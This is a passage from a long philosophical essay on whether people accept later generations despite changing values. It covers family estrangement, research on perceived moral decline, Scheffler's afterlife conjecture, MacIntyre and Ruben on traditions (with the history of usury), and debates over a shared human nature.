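Politics may not be what ended a relationship, even when people blame it. Suppose a daughter stops visiting after her father spends Thanksgiving mocking her views on immigration. He tells his friends that she can't tolerate disagreement. She tells hers that he has belittled her since she was ten and that immigration was only the latest excuse. One way to check is to see how she gets on with relatives who vote as he does. If she still has lunch every month with an aunt who shares all his opinions, those opinions are probably not why she stopped visiting him.

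Parents' and children's accounts often differ in this way. Nica notes that parents tend to blame outside circumstances, such as a divorce, whereas children tend to blame how their parents treated them, including a lack of respect for their values. A survey of only one generation will record the same quarrel as a clash of values or as mistreatment, depending on which generation it covers. None of the national figures comes from asking both sides about the same break.

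Politics alone can still cause a break in some families, particularly when a parent supports something that threatens the child directly. If a gay man's mother campaigns to annul marriages like his, her politics is part of how she treats him, so it makes little sense to ask whether politics or her treatment of him caused the break.

### Losing contact without regretting the child

This evidence could mean that acceptance depends on shared values. Mothers are more likely to lose touch with children whose values differ from theirs, and they feel less close to such children even when they stay in touch. Or it could mean that values affect how well parents and children get on, and so how often they speak, but that parents still love the children they no longer see and do not regret having them.

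The second reading fits most of the families in these studies better. Only 13% of estranged parents told YouGov they had ended the relationship, and 70% would consider mending it. Nikolajsen, Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *Estrangement between older parents and adult children*, cite research showing that estrangement from a child causes parents sorrow towards the end of their lives. *Communication Surrounding Estrangement* describes parents who were shocked to lose a relationship they had assumed would last, however strained it became. The Catholic mother in Gilligan's study did not seem to want her remarried son out of her life. She said it was "painful for me to be judgmental, but I have religion in the way".

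None of this proves that the parents have no regrets. A father who says he would reconcile may mean that he would take his daughter back if she apologised and returned to church. A lonely widow may miss her grandchildren more than her son. And 30% of the estranged parents YouGov surveyed did not say they would consider reconciling. Some may fear a violent child and others may have given up, but a few may wish they had never had the child, and none of these studies included a question about that.

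Researchers could separate the two readings by following parents and their grown children from before any break. Parent and child would each fill in the same questionnaire about their values, so the researchers need not rely on the mother's impression. They would also need to record how the two behave towards each other, because a son who disagrees kindly is very different from one who sneers. Then, for each child, they would ask the parent how often the two speak, whether the parent still loves the child, and whether the parent would choose to have that child again if the alternative were that the child had never existed.

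The best evidence would come from parents who still see all their children, including one whose values are very different from their own. If acceptance depends on values, more of these parents should regret having that child than regret having the siblings who share their values. If values affect only contact, regret should be equally rare for both. Parents who lost touch with a child for an unrelated reason, such as a bitter divorce, would show how much regret comes from losing contact alone.

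The survey would have to be anonymous. The 1,035 estranged mothers cited their children's mental health much more often than mothers in earlier research had, and one of the researchers thought this might be because the mothers were anonymous. Parents would surely find it even harder to admit wishing their child had never been born.

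## Why each generation complains that the young are worse

Few parents would tell a researcher that they regret having a child, but people readily say that the young are worse than they used to be. These complaints show how people judge the next generation as a whole, most of whom they neither know nor love. If people think so badly of their successors, it is surprising that they do not wish for different ones. The complaints may be exaggerated, in which case people have been accepting descendants who are more like them than they realise.

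### Real and invented complaints

The most popular complaint about the young credited to an ancient thinker is Socrates' supposed remark that children love luxury, have bad manners and despise authority. Quote Investigator (2010), a website that traces quotations, found that the words come from Kenneth John Freeman's Cambridge dissertation on Greek education, published in 1907. Freeman was summarising ancient critics' complaints about the young. O'Toole's *Young people* (2021) reproduces more of the passage, in which children contradict their parents and stay seated when an elder comes in. Later writers altered the wording slightly and credited it to Socrates.

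Plato has Socrates make a similar complaint in Book VIII of the *Republic*, describing a democracy so fond of freedom that fathers fear their sons, teachers flatter their pupils and old men imitate the young. Suzanne (1999) notes that people who quote this passage often leave out its mentions of slaves and resident foreigners. Including them makes it clearer that Plato was objecting to the loss of rank throughout society, and that disrespectful children were only one sign of it.

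The psychological study *Kids these days* (Protzko and Schooler, 2019) opens with a complaint from 1624 by Thomas Barnes, a London minister, that "Youth were never more sawcie". A second study, *The illusion of moral decline* (Mastroianni and Gilbert, 2023), opens with the Roman historian Livy, who thought his fellow citizens could "neither bear our immoralities nor face the remedies". Livy was blaming Romans in general, not the young in particular.

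A few quotations cannot show that every generation complained, since people who were pleased with the young had less reason to write about it. Still, Protzko and Schooler point out that if the complaints had always been right, children would have been getting steadily ruder for 2,500 years, which is hard to believe.

### Judging the young by one's own strengths

Protzko and Schooler asked American adults to compare children today with children when the adults were young. In each of the first three studies, they focused on one trait and also measured it in the adults.

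| Trait in children | Adults surveyed | Average view | Who saw the most decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respect for elders | 1,824 | Declined | Adults who most respected authority |
| Intelligence | 134 | No change | Adults with the best vocabulary scores |
| Enjoyment of reading | 1,500 | Declined | Adults who recognised the most authors |

People who respected authority more were no more likely to think that children were getting less intelligent, and politically conservative people were no more likely to think that children had stopped enjoying books. So the pattern isn't just gloomy or conservative people disliking everything about the young. The intelligence result is striking because American test scores have risen for decades, so the intelligent adults who thought children were getting less intelligent were probably wrong. It is also the least certain result, since it comes from only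 134 people.

Protzko and Schooler offer two explanations. People who are good at something notice when others are bad at it. People also remember few details about other children from decades ago, so they fill the gaps with what they themselves are like now. Suppose Ruth, who is 55, would rate her love of reading 9 out of 10. Her classmates were really about a 5, but she remembers them as a 7. Today's children are also a 5, so she sees a drop of two points where nothing has changed. Her brother, who doesn't read, remembers the same classmates as a 5 and sees no drop.

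A fourth study supported this idea. The more people enjoyed reading now, the more they remembered their childhood friends enjoying it. But among people who enjoyed reading equally, those who were better read remembered their friends enjoying it less. This counts against the simpler explanation that people who were bookish as children had bookish friends and remember them accurately.

In the fifth study, 1,500 adults took a test in which they picked out real authors from a list that included false names. The researchers then told them, at random, that they were in the top or bottom 15% of the population. Those told they had done badly said they enjoyed reading less and remembered enjoying it less as children. These altered memories made them very slightly less inclined to think that children today enjoy reading less than children used to. The standardised effect was 0.009, compared with 0.23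 for the link between being well read and complaining about children's reading.

The false scores did not measurably change what people remembered about their childhood friends. This is a problem for the theory because people who complain about the young are comparing them with the other children they grew up with, not only with their own younger selves. People's memories of their own childhoods do seem to shift towards how they see themselves now, but it is still largely a guess that this is why they complain.

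*Who Denigrates Today's Youth?* (Protzko and Schooler, 2022) extended the work to faults such as entitlement. People who scored low on entitlement were a little more likely to think that children had become entitled. But self-sufficient people were not significantly more likely to think that children had become less self-sufficient. Older people judged children more harshly on almost every trait, possibly only because the question asked about change since the respondent's own childhood, a much longer period for someone of 80 than for someone of 30. Mastroianni and Gilbert found that older people saw more moral decline in total, but no more per year.

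### Whether people have become less kind

Mastroianni and Gilbert studied the broader complaint that people in general are less kind and honest than they used to be. They collected 177 questions that pollsters asked about 220,000 Americans between 1949 and 2019. On 84% of these questions, most respondents said that morality had declined. Answers from 59 other countries between 1996 and 2007 were similar.

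In another study, Americans blamed the decline partly on individuals getting worse as they age and partly on worse people replacing better ones. The researchers measured the second belief by comparing ratings of people who had become adults since 2005 with ratings of people who had died since then. This comparison doesn't show whether Americans think the young are getting worse, because someone who thinks that the old are always nicer than the young would give the same answers.

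To check whether the decline was real, Mastroianni and Gilbert looked at survey questions about the present, such as whether people had recently let a stranger go ahead of them in line. Between 1965 and 2020, pollsters repeatedly asked 107 such questions, surveying about 4.5 million Americans in total. If people had become less kind, the answers should have got worse over time, but on average the survey year explained less than 0.3% of the variation in them.

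Their explanation combines two biases. People hear mostly about strangers' bad behaviour, so the present looks bad. Bad memories also fade or lose their emotional force faster than good ones, which makes the past look good. If this is right, people should see less decline in periods they cannot remember, and less among people they know, because they hear more good things about them.

The results supported both predictions fairly well. Americans thought that the individuals they knew had become kinder since 2005. They still rated the younger people who had entered their lives below the older ones who had left, but the gap was only about half as large as when they judged people in general. They also saw no decline before their own birth. On a seven-point scale, they gave an average of 5.14 to people living 20 years before they were born, 5.13 to people in the year of their birth and 4.27 to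 people in 2021. Mastroianni and Gilbert acknowledge that other explanations could fit these results.

### Whose standards to use

The blogger Scott Alexander doubts that the polls show morality holding steady. In *Is There An Illusion Of Moral Decline?*, he objects that most of the repeated questions cover only about 2000 to 2015. He also suspects that the statistic makes large changes look small. Over about 50 years, the share of Americans who find other people trustworthy fell from roughly 45% to 30%, yet the survey year explains only 0.8% of the variation in answers.

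His suspicion is correct. If each "yes" counts as 1 and each "no" as 0, and 37.5% of people say yes on average, the variance of the answers is 0.375 × 0.625, or about 0.234. A steady fall of 15 percentage points in the share saying yes contributes a variance of 0.15² ÷ 12, or about 0.0019, which is 0.8% of 0.234. Nearly all the variation is between people who answer in the same year, so the statistic stays tiny even when opinion shifts a good deal. On a question like this one, a figure of 0.3% could correspond to a change of about nine percentage points. Falling trust does not prove that people have become less trustworthy, since the people answering may be under the illusion that Mastroianni and Gilbert describe.

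Other measures give mixed results. Mastroianni and Gilbert cite research showing that players in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game that rewards betraying one's partner, cooperated more often in 2017 than in 1956. But *Empathy Changes Among Chinese College Students in the Context of Marketization* reports that Chinese students' empathy scores fell between 2009 and 2019, and cites a similar fall among American students between 1979 and 2009.

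A statistical blog post, *Bad to worse?* (2026), disputes the claim that Americans have complained at the same rate since 1949. The 177 poll results behind that claim come from more than 70 questions, so differences in wording could hide a trend. Pollsters have often asked in the same words about satisfaction with the country's morals and ethics, and that satisfaction clearly fell. Answers to another frequently repeated question, on whether moral values were getting better or worse, showed no clear trend. Americans may have become gloomier about one another whether or not their behavior has worsened.

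Alexander's more important objection is about what counts as morality. He found no questions about sex, marriage, religion, patriotism or hard work in the polls used to measure behaviour. When Mastroianni and Gilbert collected people's complaints, they deliberately left out subjects such as churchgoing, because people disagree about whether those are moral matters. That is a sensible way to study the decency nearly everyone values, but it leaves out much of what parents and children argue about.

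Alexander suggests that each generation absorbs the standards of its youth, and that later generations fall short of them because they are trying to meet different ones. An American born in 1940 might have learned that good people go to church and wait until marriage to have sex. By 2020, church membership had fallen from 75% to 50%, and the share of people having premarital sex had risen from 20% to 75%. By the standards this person grew up with, the complaint that the young are worse is accurate. This also explains why the decline always seems to start around the time the complainer was born.

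In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) tried to change people's view of the past. They had 240 British and American adults talk to one of two AI models, a modern one or one trained only on text published before 1930, and predict its moral verdicts. The topics included whether a married woman should take a paid job if her husband could support her. Beforehand, both groups thought people a century ago had cared more about being kind and honest than people do now. Those who talked to the pre-1930 model then lowered their rating of people a century ago from 5.49 to 4.66 out of 7, and the perceived decline disappeared. The other group's rating barely changed, from 5.54 to 5.39.

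The perceived decline also shrank when the researchers asked how well people had lived up to their values, rather than how much they valued kindness and honesty. A model trained on surviving print is a poor guide to what most people believed in 1930, and it differs from a modern model in ways other than its date. But the participants seem to have admired the people of 1930 partly because they had not heard those people's opinions. They were also judging those opinions by modern standards, and someone from 1930 who talked to the modern model might have become more convinced of moral decline.

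### Complaining without wishing the young away

In 2009, Pew Research Center's *Forty Years After Woodstock, A Gentler Generation Gap* reported that 80% of Americans thought young and old had different moral values. Seven in ten thought the older generation's were better, and so did 66% of young adults, who were too young to be misremembering a distant youth. Yet only 26% saw strong conflict between young and old, compared with 47% who saw it between rich and poor. CoGenerate's *Generation “War”?* (2022) also found that 26% saw strong conflict between young and old, at a time when 71% saw it between racial and ethnic groups.

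People can avoid conflict with the young and still wish for a different generation in their place, and neither survey included a question about that. But most complaints make better sense as a wish for the young to change than as a wish to replace them. Barnes presumably wanted saucy Londoners to mend their manners. The older adults interviewed for *Adolescence then and now* worried about busy parents, divorce and screens mainly because they feared that teenagers were missing out on closeness, and they wanted these teenagers to have better lives.

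People have less reason to be reassured about remote generations. A rude young person can reform, but wishing for a better-behaved or devout twenty-third century means wishing for different people to live in it. People also judge those they know more gently, and nobody today can know the people of that century.

### How far apart the generations are

People probably overestimate how much the generations' values differ. *In-groups, out-groups, and their contrasting perceptions of values among generational cohorts* (Heritage, Breen and Roberts, 2016) reports a survey of 157 Australians, who rated how important 44 values were to them and then guessed the ratings of another generation. Baby Boomers cared more than the youngest adults about tradition and security, and less about achievement, power and pleasure, but the differences people imagined were much larger. On the mix of values that best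 separated the generations, generation accounted for about 14% of the variation in people's own ratings and 53% in their guesses.

All three generations also said they cared more about other people's welfare than outsiders thought they did. Some of this difference may be self-flattery, and the volunteers were not a representative sample. Larger studies also suggest that the real differences between generations are modest. *A New Way to Look at the Data* (Hanel, Maio and Manstead, 2018) compares groups by how much their answers overlap, not just by the gap between their averages. Science Trends' *People from different countries age groups and with different formal education level* gives the example of British and Polish answers, which overlap by 86%, and reports that people of different ages are also mostly very similar.

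Some of the remaining difference may disappear with age, as a daughter of 25 grows into some of her father's values. Smallenbroek and Stanciu, in *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults*, used 11 years of data on 10,860 people and found few differences between generations. PsyPost's *How your personal values change as you age* notes that a survey taken at one moment cannot separate ageing from generational change.

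Generations can share broad values and still disagree about specific issues. Two people can value equality equally and disagree completely about whether it requires gay marriage. Most studies of complaints are also about behaviour and character. A teacher who complains that children no longer read is not claiming that they hold different values. The evidence that people exaggerate is therefore strongest for everyday decency and for broad values such as security. It is weakest for religion and sex, where Americans born in 1940 really have seen their standards abandoned.

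Even when people exaggerate how much the young differ from them, the similarities they overlook may not be why they accept the young. Suppose a woman believes that young people have rejected everything she cares about, and accepts them anyway. She cannot be relying on a resemblance she does not believe in, and the difference she thinks she is accepting is larger than the real one. But she has never had to live with people as different as she imagines. The young man next door still carries her shopping in, and she might feel differently about his generation if its members stopped doing such things.

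People who complain about the young can also underestimate change over longer periods, because they mostly compare the young with the world they grew up in. Protzko and Schooler's *What I Didn't Grow Up With Is Dangerous* cites the fear of Plato's Socrates that writing would make learners forgetful, a worry that hardly anyone has now. Alexander mentions an old Roman law that let a husband kill his wife if he caught her drinking, and thinks Livy would consider modern Americans morally insane. People may exaggerate how much values have changed in their children's generation and still barely notice the change over the roughly eighty generations since Livy, because those who would have minded it most are dead.

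## Traditions that stay the same while their values change

A woman with no children may spend her career on cancer research she expects to succeed only after her death. She will never meet most of the people it saves, and she has no idea what they will believe. In *The Afterlife*, lectures that became the book *Death and the Afterlife*, Scheffler (2012) argues that people depend on those who come after them far more than they realise. He uses "afterlife" to mean only that other people go on living after we die, and he is writing mainly about people who, like him, do not expect to survive death.

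### Two ways for humanity to end

Scheffler asks us to imagine that we will live a normal lifespan, but that an asteroid will destroy the earth 30 days after we die. Few people would be indifferent to this just because they would already be dead, so they must care about more than their own experiences. They would also lose interest in much of what they do now. A cancer researcher would have little reason to continue her work, since a cure may be decades away and would help people only briefly. Yet she has always known that she will die, and that never made her work seem pointless.

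The asteroid horrifies us largely because it would kill everyone we love. To remove that reason, Scheffler turns to P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which no woman has given birth for more than 25 years and humanity is slowly dying out. Everyone now alive will be dead in little more than a century anyway, and no government treats that as an emergency. Infertility adds only that nobody new will be born. If that still appals us, the reason cannot be that anyone alive will die sooner, and it cannot be love for particular future people, since nobody can say who they would have been.

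In the novel, people sink into apathy and lose interest even in sex. Scheffler needs only the more modest claim that many activities would come to seem less worthwhile, which he calls the "afterlife conjecture". If he is right, people's concern for remote generations does not depend on attachment to individuals or on having children.

Infertility would harm some living people, because the youngest would grow old with nobody to produce their food or nurse them. Scheffler replies by imagining robots that look after them, and cannot believe that people would then face the end of humanity calmly. Another objection is that James's characters despair because they grew up expecting humanity to continue. Scheffler thinks that people who had always known they were the last generation would never have gained the confidence that James's characters lost. Both replies rely on what seems plausible, and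 he admits that he is speculating.

Robin Hanson doubts that people would despair if they knew humanity was ending. In *Future Generations*, an episode of the podcast Minds Almost Meeting, he tells the philosopher Agnes Callard that people in real disasters cooperate more than films suggest. He compares the last generation to colonists on Mars who watch an asteroid wipe out the earth. They would grieve, but they might take their remaining lives more seriously. Callard replies that friends may band together against an outside threat, but that knowing humanity is ending could turn people against each other. Scheffler's main point can still hold despite this disagreement, since Hanson also finds the prospect horrifying, and people can care a great deal about future generations without despairing at the thought of losing them.

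Callard worries more that humanity is a pyramid scheme. If our lives get their meaning from the next generation, and theirs from the one after, then the last generation's lives will have no meaning, so neither will those of the generation before, and so on back to ours. Scheffler considers a similar worry, using the boy in *Annie Hall* who refuses to do his homework because the universe is expanding. He observes that people seem content if humanity will last a long time after them, and suspects that they don't know how to think about billions of years. This explains why the worry rarely troubles anyone, but doesn't show that the worry is mistaken.

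Hanson has a better answer, which is that lives could have some value of their own and gain more from what follows. Similarly, someone who takes the family on holiday enjoys the trip and also enjoys being part of a family that is having a good time. Suppose a life is worth 10 by itself, plus half of what a life in the next generation is worth. Lives in the last generation are then worth 10, those one generation earlier 15, and those two generations earlier 17.5, rising towards 20 for generations far from the end. Lives in every generation would be worth zero only if a life were worth nothing by itself. Scheffler doesn't have to claim that, since he thinks friendship and relief from pain would still matter in an infertile world.

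The infertility scenario compares having descendants with having none, but accepting descendants also means not wishing for different ones. A man could dread an empty earth and still wish that the people of 2300 would be replaced by people who shared his religion. Scheffler believes most of us hope later generations will share our most important values. But he thinks human survival also matters to us apart from this hope, even though we know people's values will change in ways we would not welcome. He also imagines a new species of nonhuman persons appearing as humans die out. He thinks they might be some consolation, depending on what they were like and how their history related to ours, but doubts we would think them as good as human successors. These are again guesses about how people would react, but his remark about history suggests that people may want their successors to continue their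 history as well as resemble them.

### Heirs and custodians

People cannot look after what they value once they are dead. Scheffler sees traditions as a way of coping with this, because they are practices meant to preserve what people value beyond one life or generation. A childless violin teacher, for example, can pass on what her own teacher taught her and think of herself as its custodian for a while.

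It is not obvious why a tradition should give anyone a reason to act. *Scheffler*, a teaching page from the University of Notre Dame's God and the Good Life, reproduces much of an essay in which Scheffler takes up this problem. Suppose a woman lights candles every Friday evening, as her grandmother did. If her only reason is that people did it in the past, it is a poor one, because people have done almost everything in the past. If she does it because the candles express gratitude, the tradition itself seems to give her no reason, since she could express gratitude some other way.

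Scheffler answers with twelve possible reasons to follow a tradition. One is that a long tradition stores more experience than one person could gather. The woman may also light the candles out of loyalty to her grandmother, or because she has come to stand for what the tradition stands for. Several of the reasons concern time. People can return to a house but not to a year, so Scheffler calls them "homeless in time". Someone who performs a ritual that others performed before her birth and will perform after her death gains something like a home in time.

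These reasons are agent-relative, since a neighbour who admires the candles has no such reason to light any. Some also last better than others when values change. If the woman's daughter becomes an atheist, she can still light the candles out of loyalty, but she can hardly do it because she stands for what they originally meant.

The politician Edmund Burke, writing against the French Revolution in 1790, described society as a partnership between the living, the dead and those not yet born. He thought no single generation was entitled to dissolve it, because its aims take many generations to achieve. In *A Partnership for the Ages*, Dees defends a version of this idea in which people owe their successors a decent world and owe their predecessors respect for their legacy. These duties conflict when the legacy is itself indecent. A generation that inherits slavery cannot both preserve it out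 of respect for the dead and leave its successors a decent world. Because the living cannot discuss this with the other partners, they have to decide for themselves which parts of the legacy deserve respect.

### A tradition as a long argument

The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre thought that people keep a tradition alive by arguing about it. His examples include a university, whose members continually disagree about what a university ought to be. Waggish's *Alasdair MacIntyre on Tradition* quotes him as saying that "when a tradition becomes Burkean, it is always dying or dead". This is a little unfair to Burke, who also wrote that a state with no means of change has no means of preserving itself. On MacIntyre's view, someone who wants to change a tradition's values may be taking part in it as fully as someone who defends them.

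*MacIntyre, Narrative Rationality and Faith* (Early, 2001) explains how MacIntyre thinks such arguments develop. Members of a tradition start from texts and teachers whose authority they don't systematically question. Later they notice contradictions, or meet outsiders who live differently, and reinterpret the texts in response. Usually they can do this with ideas they already have. But sometimes their methods stop settling disputes and only reveal new problems, so the tradition fails by its own standards. MacIntyre calls this an "epistemological crisis". Individuals can have one too. *Epistemological crises, dramatic narrative, and the philosophy of science* (MacIntyre, 2012) mentions a man who believes that his colleagues value him highly, is suddenly fired, and must rethink what years of friendly remarks meant.

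A new view resolves a tradition's crisis if it solves the problems that the old view could not, explains why the old view ran into them, and keeps some fundamental continuity with the beliefs and practices that had defined the tradition until then.

Sometimes members find the solution in a rival tradition. Early points out that such a solution can meet every condition except continuity, in which case the rival has won. Galileo and Newton overcame the limits of medieval physics and could explain why it had failed, so physicists had good reason to switch. People who hold the new view after such a change replace the old tradition's members rather than being their heirs, but that does not make the change bad.

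### How Christians came to accept interest

The medieval Church taught that charging interest on a loan was the sin of usury, however low the rate. The Council of Vienne, held in France (1311–1312), ruled that anyone who stubbornly denied this should be punished as a heretic. Theologians cited Jesus's instruction to lend without expecting anything in return. They also argued that interest was unjust because a borrower uses up money by spending it, so a lender who wants the money back and a fee for its use is charging twice for the same thing.

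Trade made the ban on usury hard to apply. A merchant who lent 100 florins for a year could lose the chance to make a ten-florin profit. Theologians came to allow lenders compensation for losses and then, after long disputes, for missed profits. But as opportunities to invest spread, more and more lenders could claim missed profits. Merchants also combined several permitted contracts to produce a fixed return, and theologians disagreed about whether the result was usury. By MacIntyre's standards this looks like a crisis, or close to one, because the accepted methods no longer settled cases.

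The prevailing view eventually became that lenders may charge a moderate rate for what they give up but may not exploit a borrower's need. John Calvin defended a similar view in the sixteenth century. The Catholic Church was slower to accept interest. In 1745 Pope Benedict XIV repeated that nobody may charge for the loan itself, but he allowed that a lender might have other grounds for payment. In the 1830s Vatican officials told priests not to trouble people who took interest at the legal rate, and the Church's 1917 legal code permitted it.

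This view meets MacIntyre's conditions fairly well. It settles what the merchant may charge. It can also explain why the ban once worked better. When many borrowers were poor and lenders had little else to do with their money, interest was often just profit from hardship, but that changed when merchants began borrowing to trade. It also keeps the old concern for borrowers in need, the same scriptures and the idea that a fair exchange must not take advantage of either side.

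So a Catholic banker in 1920 who lends a baker money at 5%, and would be ashamed to charge a starving family 50%, is an heir of the bishops at Vienne. Calvin was also their heir on this subject, although the bishops would have condemned both men. Jeremy Bentham is better classed as a replacement. In 1787 he argued that adults of sound mind should be free to borrow on any terms they accept. He could solve the merchant's problem, and he explained the ban partly as the product of religious prejudice. But he gave up the idea that lenders can wrong borrowers by charging a rate they freely agreed to, and with it most of what the bishops were trying to protect.

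The Church may have given in to bankers and found its reasons afterwards, at least in part. But MacIntyre's conditions concern whether the new view is better, not why people adopted it. A greater worry is that the people who tell the story of continuity already hold the new view, and with enough ingenuity they could probably tell such a story about almost any change.

### Disputes over who the heirs are

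During the Reformation, Protestants and Catholics both claimed to be the true successors of the early Church. Ruben (2013), in *Traditions and True Successors*, uses their dispute to show that a tradition can apparently stop and start again. Protestants could admit that Catholics were continuous with medieval Christianity and still claim to have revived an older faith that Catholics had neglected for centuries but that had survived in the New Testament.

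Ruben holds that later people are faithful to earlier ones to the extent that their beliefs and practices are similar. Several groups can be equally faithful in different ways, and he thinks the Roman Catholic and Greek Orthodox churches are an example. Nobody can settle a dispute over which group is more faithful by counting shared beliefs, because some beliefs matter more than others and the two sides disagree about which ones. The amount of similarity required is also vague.

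Ruben objects to asking what the founders would say if they were alive now, because the answer depends on which of their beliefs we hold fixed. Suppose a bishop from Vienne met the banker of 1920. The bishop would condemn the banker if he kept his theory of money, but he might approve if he kept his concern for the poor and learned how modern business works. No fact about the actual bishop shows which he would do.

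Faithfulness to a tradition's origins can also fade gradually. Ruben points out that a second generation can be faithful to the first, and a third to the second, without the third being faithful to the first. If each generation kept 95% of the commitments it inherited, chosen at random, and never revived a lost one, about 60% of the original commitments would remain after ten generations and under 2% after 80, roughly the number of generations since Livy. This could happen without any rebellion, since each generation would agree with its parents about nearly everything.

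### Conquest and willing conversion

Causal continuity requires only that earlier people helped cause what later people believe or do, a condition that is easy to meet. A son who becomes a gambler to spite his puritan father meets it, and so does an AI system trained on human writing. Ruben argues that a tradition also requires similarity, since otherwise we could not tell people who follow it from people who reject it. Similarity alone is not enough either. If some ancient Chinese Buddhists had the same ideas as modern anarchists but did not influence them, the two groups would not share a tradition.

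Suppose an army conquers a country, burns its temples and sends the children to schools run by the conquerors' priests. A century later, everyone in the country belongs to the conquerors' religion. There is little cultural continuity, because the new religion did not grow out of the old one. The conquerors imposed it without letting the old religion's defenders argue their case. This is true even though an unbroken causal chain connects the old society to the new one, and people may even celebrate the new festivals on the old dates.

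Now suppose that missionaries visit a neighbouring country, whose people argue with them freely for two generations and then convert. They adopt the same religion as the conquered country and keep just as little of their own. Under MacIntyre's continuity condition, the converts in both countries are replacements. Yet an ancestor would surely find the willing conversion easier to accept. People who ask for continuity may therefore partly want their descendants to change their minds freely and for reasons, which is different from wanting them to keep any particular belief.

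Free argument does not make every outcome acceptable, however. Imagine a charity founded to care for disabled children. Over a century, sincere debate convinces its trustees that some of these children's lives are not worth living, and they begin killing those children. Knowing that the debates were sincere would not make the founders feel better. They might be more horrified than they would be by killings at an unrelated hospital, because the trustees are using the founders' money and name. The founders seem to have special reasons to be angry, as a parent can have with a child.

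### Whether continuity matters for its own sake

People might want continuity only because it tends to preserve some of their values. To test this, we can compare two imaginary populations in 2300 that share the same values, which are about as far from ours as ours are from Livy's. One population grew out of our own institutions and arguments. Machines raised the other from frozen embryos after everyone else had died, and its members know nothing of our history. Both populations are human and descended from people alive today. If continuity mattered only for preserving values, we would have no reason to prefer either population.

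Most people would probably prefer the population that grew out of ours, and they would have good reasons. Only its members could finish the cancer researcher's work. They could also correct injustices that we didn't, and remember the people who tried. Continuity therefore seems to matter even when values are equal.

But these reasons depend on the later people sharing at least some of our concerns. If they inherited our laboratories but came to think it wrong to treat disease, the researcher would gain nothing from having them as heirs. Continuity seems to make the surviving values more important, rather than adding a fixed amount of value. This is the kind of interaction Kagan warned about, and it means continuity could matter a great deal or hardly at all, depending on which values survive.

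People are also inclined to see continuity where they approve of the result, calling a change they like a development and one they dislike a betrayal. Ruben asks whether National Socialism was really any form of socialism, and most socialists would readily say it was not. They may well be right. But if people decide who their heirs are based on whom they approve of, they can't then use continuity to justify their approval.

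Hanson imagines a grocer whose family has run the same shop for ten generations and whose children would rather write software. He says some parents in the past would have been tempted to disown them. The grocer's reaction should depend on what he thought he was handing down. He has no heir if it was the grocery trade, but if it was honest dealing, he may see a daughter who writes software as carrying on the family tradition, and be much less sure about a son who kept the shop but cheated the customers.

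## Shared human nature as a reason to trust later generations

An army can burn a country's temples and teach its children another faith, but those children's grandchildren will still fall in love, quarrel with their brothers and cry at funerals. This might comfort someone worried about the future. However much values change, later humans will feel pain, love, grief and curiosity, so their world will contain much that we value.

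If shared human nature is why people accept later generations, their acceptance depends on expecting their descendants to be like them in basic ways, despite differences of culture. They could be wrong to rely on this similarity, because human feelings may be less stable than people suppose, and a society could have all of those feelings and still be dreadful.

### Whether human values have a stable core

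In *Tales from the Drift Wars*, the game designer Frank Lantz paraphrases a conversation about this between Hanson and the AI researcher Katja Grace. Grace suggested that the values that change most are instrumental, meaning people hold them for the sake of something else, while core values such as experiencing happiness change little. Hanson replied that ancient people cared much less about happiness than we do. He took the main lesson of anthropology to be that humans are highly malleable, and thought their values could change to any degree over time.

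In another of the conversations, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz took a view closer to Grace's. He would be mostly content with a civilisation that filled the galaxy and had the values of China in 2000 BC, though he does not share them. He thought the same of most past human civilisations because of the way biological humans function. Hanson listed things that ancient visitors would hold against us, such as abandoning their gods, talking back to authority and caring more about romance than family devotion. Mowshowitz answered that much ancient worship was transactional, so people who had worshipped Apollo for practical reasons would not mind stopping once those reasons had gone. That may be true of some Greeks, but a devout one might still expect Apollo to punish us.

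Hanson also asked how abstractly to describe what must survive. A man who loves a particular song might not mind losing it if people still listen to hip hop, or losing hip hop if they still have music, or even losing music if they enjoy something equally skilful and expressive. Hanson could find no principle for deciding where to stop. Grace replied that people have reason to preserve whatever it is they value. She is surely right, but Hanson's question is still a problem for the floor argument. A description as vague as "they will have something like music" will fit almost any society, but it offers little comfort to someone who loves Schubert.

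The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Hanson told the computer scientist Scott Aaronson that he expects laughter, love and law to last in some form, because they exist for functional reasons. He complained that people then insist on the human versions. His confidence depends on the functions lasting too. For example, parents' love helps to keep babies alive, and it might be less likely to last in a society that kept them alive in another way.

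One reader of Grace's own post, *Robin Hanson and I talk about AI risk*, said that children's laughter, dance, spring sunshine and a good meal are part of a core of human experience that people overlook when they focus on cultural differences. This reader thought that raising children usually works because the brain's structure limits what children can learn from their upbringing. Another reader saw no clear bounds on where the values of a technologically advanced society might end up.

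### Common feelings and different customs

The best-known evidence for shared feelings comes from the highlands of New Guinea. In the late 1960s, the psychologists Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen told short stories to Fore people who had little contact with outsiders, and asked them to choose the matching face from a few photographs. Most chose a sad face for someone whose child had died and a happy one for someone whose friends had come, but they did not reliably distinguish fear from surprise. Later research found a bigger difference on the Trobriand Islands, also in Papua New Guinea, where adolescents tended to see a threat in the wide-eyed, gasping face that Westerners usually read as fear.

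Romantic love also seems to be widespread. In 1992 the anthropologists William Jankowiak and Edward Fischer reported finding signs of it in 147 of the 166 societies whose records they searched, and they suspected that observers had overlooked it in most of the others. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz found common patterns in values across dozens of countries. People tended to rate the welfare of those close to them as very important and power over others as much less so, and even if they were presenting themselves favorably, they did so in similar ways.

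The ways people act on these feelings vary much more. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide some money, and the other can accept the offer or reject it, which leaves both with nothing. When researchers ran the game in 15 small-scale societies, average offers ranged from about a quarter of the money among the Machiguenga of Peru to more than half among the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia.

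Grief may vary too. The anthropologist Nancy Scheper-Hughes worked in a shantytown in north-east Brazil where many babies died. In *Death Without Weeping* (1992), she reported that mothers often showed little grief for a sickly infant, and sometimes withheld care from one they expected to lose. She thought extreme poverty had shaped their love itself. Marilyn Nations and Linda-Anne Rebhun, who also worked in the region, thought such mothers did grieve but hid it for religious reasons. Many mothers believed that a dead baby becomes an angel, and that its mother's tears would wet its wings and stop it flying to heaven.

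Grace therefore seems to be right that people everywhere share many feelings, and Hanson is right that those feelings leave room for very different ways of life. But everyone in these studies had much the same kind of brain, so the studies show only what culture and circumstances can do, not what would happen if people changed their own biology. Hanson also considers such changes, and thinks that even digital copies of human minds could eventually become strange without any obvious limit. Ten generations of ordinary births would probably alter human nature very little, so people in 2300 should still have those shared feelings unless humans have changed their biology enough to remove them.

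### What the floor leaves out

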